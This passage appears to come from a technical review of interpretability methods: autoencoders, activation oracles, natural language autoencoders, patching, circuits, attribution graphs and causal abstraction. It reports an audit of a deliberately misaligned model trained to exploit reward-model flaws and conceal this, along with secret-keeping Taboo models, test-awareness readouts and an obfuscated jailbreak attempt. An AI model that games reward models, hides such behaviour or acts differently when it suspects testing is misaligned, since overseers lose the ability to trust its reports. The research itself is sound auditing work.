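*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, a fixed random projection determined when each feature was active, and training could change only the rest of the autoencoder. About 30 per cent of the features still had label scores above 0.7. Other versions with partly frozen weights scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders.

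This evidence does not prove that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it does. They tested one family of models and used one language model to write the labels. Text may also be an unusually easy case, because single words already carry meaning. In work on chess, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

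An investigator without the training history may not have the weights from step 0, but re-randomising requires only the trained model's final weights. The re-randomised versions are also the stricter comparison, since they resembled the trained model more closely than the step 0 model did. This is probably because they keep the scale of the trained model's weights.

### Asking questions about activations

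Labelling features takes two steps, and either can go wrong. Activation oracles skip the features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. To insert an activation v, they reserve a position in the oracle's prompt and change the residual stream there early in the network:

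new h = h + (length of h)·v / (length of v)

The prompt then continues with a question, such as whether the text is positive. The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to the model, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from, a task that needs no human labels. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one H100 chip.

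In one test, researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, where the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle had to name the word, though the only activations it had been trained on came from the original Gemma. It succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent.

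Another test used models that had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people. Given only the activations for "My name is" and a name, oracles for three open-weight models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent without the oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The facts were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations. But the oracles were wrong much more often than right, and their answers included no warning of this. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

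An oracle may also answer correctly without drawing on the model's reasoning. Much of its training consists of predicting nearby words, so it might reconstruct the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. It is also a language model, so it might answer from its own knowledge. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested for both problems, mostly with Qwen 3 32B.

To rule out text inversion, the researchers wrote maths problems in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. They took activations from neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, so that the words were identical but the problems differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information in 59 per cent of the cases where nothing was missing.

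For the second problem, they asked about topics that Qwen avoids because of Chinese censorship, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The oracle described the facts that Qwen withheld, but it sometimes did so more readily without any activations. The oracle had learned the same facts as Qwen, and oracle training had apparently weakened the censorship. Anyone who uses an oracle can check for this by asking the same question without the activations.

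The oracle also gave vague or generic answers, which made up 49.4 per cent of a separate set of 77 answers about reasoning tasks. When it had to predict the answers to sums, it gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369. It did better on narrower tasks. For example, when researchers pushed the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced vagueness and invented detail.

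### Translating activations into text and back

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and an investigator has to think of the right question to ask it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements with an autoencoder whose middle layer is English text. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the activation from the text alone.

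loss = average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

In the first stage of training, another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads passages and guesses what a model's activations would represent at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, and penalises it for straying too far from its original writing style. This raises the variance explained to between 60 and 80 per cent.

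The texts can suggest ideas that nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts for its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

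Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some texts by intervening on the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the text to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in texts about even numbers, and the model chose odd numbers more often.

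These tests show that the activations influence the output, but they don't confirm everything the text says about the activations. Šekrst and Geld argue that the edited direction carries the new content, so the model may react as it would to a prompt with the same message. They raise a similar objection to results on whether Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. The texts mention testing more often for evaluations than for ordinary use, and less often when the prompts are more realistic. We would see the same pattern if the activations represented "this prompt looks artificial" without any belief about being tested.

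Their central argument is that a text can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without describing it. For the example network, a verbaliser could write "Tuesday" for (1, 0) and "banana" for (2, 1). Once the reconstructor learned this code, its reconstructions would explain 100 per cent of the variance.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that something close to this can happen. The experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Claude was asked for deliberately false guesses in the first stage of training.

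| First-stage guesses | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning (%) | Plausible claims, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61, 70 | 21, 7.6 |
| Deliberately false | 33, 68 | 0.08, 0.7 |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the first less accurate. This may be partly because both usually quoted the last token correctly, and a text about the last token alone can explain 67 per cent of the variance. Training did remove useless additions: when Claude ended every guess by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps.

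The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate, but much of its output is still made up. Its claims about the input were plausible 64 per cent of the time for general themes, 28 per cent for names and 24 per cent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read its output for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. Anyone can check claims about the input against the input itself, but there is no such check for claims about what the model believes or intends, and nobody knows whether those are more or less accurate.

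There is good evidence that the verbaliser's texts depend on more than the input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave identical text to three Taboo models with different secret words, and the verbaliser's answers differed. Text inversion would have given the same answer for all three. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each Taboo model, translated the difference into text, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. It also found that an autoencoder usually still works on a lightly fine-tuned copy of its model, which helps an investigator who lacks the resources to train a new one.

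### Judging the methods by their use

Some researchers accept these faults and argue that we should judge a method by whether it helps with a practical task. Barez and colleagues call this pragmatic interpretability. On this view, it doesn't matter much if another seed would give different features or half the sentences in a readout are false, as long as the investigator learns something true that they would otherwise have missed.

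The strongest evidence for this defence comes from an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained it on documents about a made-up study of flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find the root cause of this behaviour. The agent could succeed without access to the training data when it used a natural language autoencoder, but a sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help.

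The audit was easier than a real one in one respect, because the team used a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the texts mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not reward models. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

Judging these methods by their use also requires comparing them with simpler ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could detect when a model was making something up, but so could a simple prompt. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether readouts reveal things that Qwen3-8B fails to report when asked, such as the native language of an essay's author. Qwen was more accurate when it read the translated activations than when it read the essay. But a stronger model, Claude Opus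 4.8, did much better from the essay alone. They also cite a study in which several methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

Their results also show that a better reconstruction score does not always mean a more useful readout. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. Rewarding true claims for a short time at the end of training made the texts more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

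Usefulness is a reasonable standard for a method that generates hypotheses, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time spent checking it. But usefulness is a poor reason to believe a readout that nobody can check. Anthropic could confirm why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian by looking through the training data. An outside investigator with only the weights could have reached the same hypothesis, but would have had to test it by experimenting on the model.

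## Tracing how the parts produce an output

An investigator can know when each part of a model is active without knowing how the parts combine to produce an answer. In the example network, h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 is active only when both are on. To find out how the network uses these two units, the investigator can change the value of one while the network runs and watch the output.

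### Changing one part at a time

Ablation, the simplest intervention, overwrites a part's activation with a fixed value to remove what that part contributes on a particular input. As we saw earlier, setting h2 to 0 changes only the output for (1, 1), so h2 appears to handle the case where both inputs are on.

This conclusion partly depends on setting the part to 0. Many researchers instead use mean ablation, which sets the part to its average activation over some dataset. h2 averages 0.25 over the four inputs.

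| Inputs | Normal output | h2 set to 0 | h2 set to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| One on | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both on | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

With mean ablation, h2 seems to matter for every input.

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on a different input. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a part as

effect = score on the normal run − score on the run with the replaced activation

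The score can be any number that tracks the behaviour, such as the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. If we run the example network on (1, 1) but give h2 the value it has on (1, 0), the output changes from 0 to 2, so the effect is 0 − 2 = −2.

Each kind of replacement value rests on an assumption:

- Zero assumes that an activation of 0 means "absent". This is reasonable for a relu unit, but many other parts are never at 0 in normal use.
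- The mean assumes that the average is neutral and that the investigator averaged over the right dataset. On the four inputs, h2 is never 0.25.
- A value from another input assumes that the two inputs differ only in the respect under study.

Any of them can put the network in a state that it would never reach by itself. For example, ablating h2 on (1, 1) gave h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, which no input to the example network produces. Saphra objected to ablation because a network may behave erratically in such states.

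Path patching replaces a value along one connection only. Suppose we run the network on (1, 1) and replace x1 with its value from (0, 1), which is 0:

| Connection changed | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x1 to h2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Switching x1 off lowers the output by 1 through h1 and raises it by 2 through h2. Patching x1 everywhere at once would have shown only the net rise of 1.

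A large model has too many connections to test by hand. Barez and colleagues describe an automatic method called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection and discarding those with an effect below a chosen threshold. It needs a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

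effect ≈ gradient × (normal value − replacement value)

The estimate can miss effects that involve a threshold. On (0, 0), h2 is below its threshold, so its gradient is 0 and the estimated effect of changing its inputs is also 0. But feeding h2 the inputs from (1, 1) would change the output by 2.

### Three tests for a circuit

The parts and connections that an investigator keeps after this kind of search form a circuit, a subset of the model that supposedly carries out one task. The usual tests of a circuit are faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Arora and colleagues calculate the first two as

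faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − baseline) / (score of the whole model − baseline)

completeness = (score of everything except the circuit − baseline) / (score of the whole model − baseline)

The baseline is the score with all the candidate parts ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does as well alone as the whole model does, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it. Minimality requires that the circuit have no unnecessary parts. Faithfulness measures only whether the model still produces the output when everything outside the circuit is ablated, so a circuit can be faithful even if the investigator has misunderstood what its parts do.

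For the example network, we can define the score as the output with one input on minus the output with both inputs on, and ablate parts by setting them to zero.

| Units kept | Output, one on | Output, both on | Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| h2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of 2 for h2 alone is a failure because the target is 1. Only the two units together form a faithful circuit. A third unit, relu(x1 + x2 − 3), would never be active on these inputs, so a circuit of all three units would still be perfectly faithful and complete, but not minimal.

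Testing a circuit for completeness can reveal backup parts. Even if the circuit is perfectly faithful, the model might still succeed without it because another part could take over the task.

Arora and colleagues applied the first two tests to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the score is the difference between the two logits. They ranked MLP units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences per task, kept the top ones, and tested these circuits on 40 other pairs. About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same unit at two token positions as two units. Keeping the highest-ranked units doesn't show that each is necessary, so the circuits may not be minimal.

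According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. A part may also have other roles besides the one it has in the circuit. In describing a tool for studying attention heads, Anthropic notes that a head can behave quite differently on varied text than on the dataset for one task.

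### Matching an algorithm to the network

Researchers can test a claim about what the parts compute by checking whether an algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. They assign each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network. In an interchange intervention, they run both the algorithm and the network on one input, but give one variable and its matching part the values they have on another input. The algorithm is a causal abstraction if its output matches the network's for every such swap. In a large model, researchers can test only a sample of swaps.

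Here are two algorithms that give the right output for all four inputs of the example network:

Counting: N = number of inputs on; B = 1 if both are on, otherwise 0; output = N − 2·B

Logical: E = 1 if at least one input is on, otherwise 0; B as above; output = 1 if E is 1 and B is 0, otherwise 0

We assign N or E to h1, and B to h2. Then we run everything on (1, 1), but take the first variable from (1, 0):

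| | First variable or h1 | B or h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting algorithm | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Logical algorithm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The logical algorithm fails. The counting algorithm also passes all the other swaps, because h1 equals N and h2 equals B on all of these inputs. The match would not hold for inputs of 0.5, and other algorithms might pass the same tests.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by changing what the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The logical algorithm treats h1 as the same for (1, 0) and (1, 1), since at least one input is on in both. If the algorithm were right, we could swap h1's activations between the two cases without changing the output. The swap in the table changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to −1, so causal scrubbing also rejects the logical algorithm.

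### A transformer that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm of a whole trained transformer. The model is very small, with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP units. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

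The transformer's method also resembles a clock. It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2π·k/113. Each number n then has the angle w·n, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine. The trigonometric identities for adding angles are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

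The embedding matrix supplies the cosines and sines of the two numbers, and the attention and MLP layers combine them. For each possible answer c, the output weights then calculate

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

A weight matrix can do this easily because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c. The result reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

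With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For example, at k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network adds up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

To find this algorithm, Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix, treating each coordinate as a function of the input number. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. They then multiplied the MLP's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives a table of how strongly each unit raises each answer's score. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each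 of the five frequencies, reproduced this table almost exactly.

That much came from the weights. To see what the MLP computes, they ran the network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers and measured the activations along the ten directions. For the cosine direction at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb)

which is close to 44.1·cos(w(a + b)), as the identity requires. Across the ten directions, the predicted cosine or sine of a + b accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance. Of the 512 units, 433 were well described by simple combinations of sines and cosines at one frequency.

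Ablations tested whether the network depends on these waves:

| Change to the trained network | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the waves at the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing, which would give an error of about 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the error significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

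The two restricted versions did better than the original network, so the network also does something the algorithm leaves out. The algorithm accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the rest slightly harms the predictions. But the original error is so small that changes in it can be hard to interpret. When Nanda and colleagues ablated the connection that bypasses the MLP, the error roughly quadrupled if they replaced its values with zeros and roughly tripled if they used the mean, yet accuracy did not change either way. The large rise in error to 5.27 is more convincing evidence.

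The paper also studies how the algorithm developed during training, which required records that a post-optimisation explanation lacks.

| Finding | Evidence used |
|---|---|
| The network represents numbers as angles at a few frequencies | Final weights |
| The MLP computes the cosine and sine of a + b | Final weights, and activations on all pairs |
| The network needs the five frequencies | Ablations of the final network |
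| The algorithm formed before performance on new pairs jumped | Checkpoints |
| The network learns to generalise only with regularisation | New training runs |

The network was trained on 30 per cent of the pairs and memorised them long before it could handle the others. To find out what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues tested the checkpoints with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network only memorised. The algorithm then developed until about pass 9,400, while performance barely changed. Performance on new pairs jumped only after that, as training removed the memorised answers.

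An investigator with only the finished network could have reached the first three findings. They would have had to work out the task, but could have done so by running every pair. Most models have too many possible inputs for this, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that even this small network took a lot of manual work.

The explanation also depended on choosing the right kind of wave. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies networks that multiply instead of adding. An ordinary Fourier transform of these networks shows many frequencies, which made the algorithm look hard to interpret. But if we write each number as a power of the same base, we can multiply numbers by adding their exponents. For example, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, then 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* relabels the numbers by these exponents and finds only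 a few frequencies and an algorithm much like the one for addition.

An explanation of one trained network may not hold for another that does the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in an image generator. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

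### Attribution graphs

A large language model does too many things for anyone to explain it in this way, but an investigator can try to trace how it produced one token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that represents such a trace as an attribution graph, and tested it on an 18-layer model and on Claude Haiku 3.5.

The first step is to build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder substitutes for the MLPs. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The replacement model only approximates the original. For the 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident.

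To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy by adding an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the scaling factors in the normalisation layers and the attention patterns, which are the proportions in which each head mixes information from different positions. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

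With everything else frozen, each feature has a simple linear effect on the inputs of later features, so the strength of a connection, or edge, is

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight measures how much s adds to the input of t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, without passing through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, apart from any constant bias. If we treat the example network's units as features, the graph for (1, 1) has these edges:

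| Edge | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to h2 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| h1 to output | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| h2 to output | 1 × (−2) | −2 |

The contributions from the two edges into h2 and its bias of −1 add up to 1, which is h2's activation. The contributions from the two edges into the output add up to 0.

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes, including features, by a factor of ten and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. People then group the remaining features by hand, for example putting together all those related to Texas.

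### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this method to trace how Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". A direct path also links "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

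They tested this account by inhibiting groups of features in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened the group that promotes capitals and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited the group that promotes capitals, the model's answer was no longer a capital. The same study included the earlier experiment in which California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

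Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of these checks are weaker than they look, because their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. Arora and colleagues provide independent support. They traced the same task through ordinary MLP units in Llama 3.1 8B and found small sets of units for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing those units changed the answer.

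In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also disturbed the corrected copy and the original model in the same way and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of steps than for long ones.

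Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. Even in those cases, they say they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Steps missing from the graphs

Some steps are hidden in the error terms, where tracing stops because an error term has edges leading out of it but none leading in. The transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features and still left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 80 per cent of the inputs to nodes, weighted by importance, came from features or prompt tokens. Only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because a path has to avoid error terms at every step.

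Tracing can work much worse on unusual prompts. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal. They suspect the transcoder did badly because such text is so unlike normal prompts.

Using the model's own units avoids the reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues found that units did worse than transcoders on every measure they used, while Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of units were as small and faithful as those made of sparse autoencoder features. These results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active units to zero, and their measures included how easy the units were to interpret. Arora and colleagues did not compare units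 with cross-layer transcoders.

Freezing the attention patterns also hides why the model looks back at a particular word. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The original graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by breaking down the attention score. Writing each of the two lists in the score's formula as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features.

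For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle on "Sally" in the input to those heads, Claude stopped copying the name and predicted common names for aunts. The change had to be made in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the other heads' attention was frozen, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. Like the weight tables described earlier, the method doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because positions compete for attention.

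Tassis and Crovella (2026) also trace why heads attend where they do. Their method needs only one run of the model, with no replacement model or patching.

Inactive features are missing from the graphs too. The example network's graph for (1, 0) would show x1 activating h1 and h1 producing an output of 1. It would omit h2, although the output is 1 only because h2 stays inactive. Claude has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about a familiar person, an investigator has to notice that the features for declining are missing from the graph, for example by comparing it with the graph for an invented name.

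Generalizing from single prompts to a rule remains difficult. Claude Haiku 3.5 appears to add 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One computes the last digit of the sum, 5, from the final 6 and 9, while others estimate the sum's size. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model output 91.

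In a joint review from August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from several organisations discuss evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, much as the small transformer did. Attribution graphs instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits. The researchers suggest that transcoders can break up a geometric structure while still reproducing the outputs. They also describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but don't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Researchers usually find a general algorithm by comparing many related inputs, as Nanda and colleagues did with all 12,769 pairs.

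## Checking whether another explanation fits as well

The counting algorithm passed every swap we tried on the example network, but other algorithms might pass too. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. To find out, an investigator has to look for other explanations that meet the criteria, which is easiest in networks small enough to check by hand.

### Two networks with the same answers

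Here is a rival to the example network:

g1 = relu(x1 − x2)

g2 = relu(x2 − x1)

output = g1 + g2

| x1, x2 | Example network: h1, h2 | Rival network: g1, g2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same outputs on the four inputs but compute them differently. The example network adds its inputs, whereas the rival subtracts one from the other and outputs the size of the difference. On (2, 0), which is not one of the four, the example network gives 0 and the rival gives 2.

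An investigator who has the weights can tell the two networks apart without finding such an input. The first-layer weights are 1, 1, 1, 1 in one network and 1, −1, −1, 1 in the other, and no reordering or rescaling of units turns one set into the other. A summary of the weights might not show this difference. For example, both first-layer matrices have singular values of 2 and 0. Activations also distinguish the networks, even on the four inputs. A probe on the example network can tell (0, 0) from (1, 1) but not (0, 1) from (1, 0), while a probe on the rival can distinguish only the second pair.

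Knowing all of a network's weights doesn't settle how to describe its computation. For a network with two on/off inputs, "exactly one input is on", "the inputs differ" and "the sum is odd" are all true of the same two of the four input combinations. Someone wiring two switches to one lamp would probably think of the sum, since each flip should change the light, while someone comparing two sensors would say that the inputs differ. These descriptions disagree only on inputs that the network may never receive.

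### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common rival explanations are by training networks small enough that they could list the candidates. Their main network does the same task as the example network, but has two hidden layers of three units each. They define an explanation as a set of logic gates and their locations in the network.

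They searched for explanations in two ways. One starts from circuits:

1. Delete every possible combination of units and connections, and keep the circuits that still give the right answers.
2. For each unit in a circuit, look for a cut-off that turns its activations into 0s and 1s, so that the unit acts as a logic gate on the units that feed into it.

Several cut-offs can be suitable. In the example network, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. With a cut-off of 0.5 it detects whether at least one input is on, and with a cut-off of 1.5 it detects whether both are on.

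The other search starts from algorithms. Méloux and colleagues took a logical formula, assigned its intermediate steps to groups of units in every possible way, and kept the assignments that passed all the interchange interventions. In their main example, they tried two formulas.

| What might not be unique | Result for the main example |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits gave the right answers |
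| The interpretation of a circuit | 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total |
| The algorithm | Both formulas matched perfectly |
| The algorithm's location | 159 perfect assignments for the two formulas |

Researchers tested all 56 formulas that could fit in a second network of the same size, and four matched perfectly. One of the network's sparsest circuits had 24 interpretations. One first-layer unit computes "not both" in half of these interpretations and "neither" in the other half, depending on the cut-off.

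As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect assignment.

The larger counts overstate the problem somewhat. Two circuits count as different even if the only difference is an extra connection that has no effect. The cut-off test is also easier to pass because it involves no interventions. The logical algorithm from the previous section ("at least one is on, and not both") fits all four ordinary runs of the example network, and only an intervention showed that it was wrong. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss because they passed tests that used interventions.

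Tasks with only four inputs also provide few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But even with richer data, they found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Nobody has made a comparable count in a large language model, where listing all the circuits is infeasible.

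### How a flexible mapping can fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched each variable to a group of units. Researchers often match variables to directions instead, using distributed alignment search. This method learns a change of coordinates for a layer, swaps some of the new coordinates between two runs, and converts the result back into ordinary activations. The change of coordinates is usually linear, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

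If we allow any reversible change of coordinates, we can rescue the logical algorithm, whose variables are E (at least one input is on) and B (both are on). Suppose we translate between these variables and the example network's activations as follows:

| E, B | h1, h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 4, 2 | 0 |

The first three rows are the activations that the four inputs produce. The last combination never occurs naturally, so we can choose its activations, and (4, 2) gives the algorithm's output. Now every swap agrees with the algorithm. For example, taking E from (1, 0) while running (1, 1) leaves E at 1 and B at 1, so the activations stay at (2, 1) and the output stays at 0. A linear change of coordinates could not achieve this, because it would make the output a sum of one contribution from E and one from B, and "E and not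 B" is not such a sum.

The network and the algorithm are both unchanged since the earlier test rejected the algorithm. The algorithm fits now only because we put the missing logic into the translation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible in general. If the change of coordinates can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

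- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition explains much of this result. If each input produces a distinct pattern of activations in a layer, a complex enough mapping can identify the input from that pattern, compute what the algorithm would do, and set activations that produce the answer.

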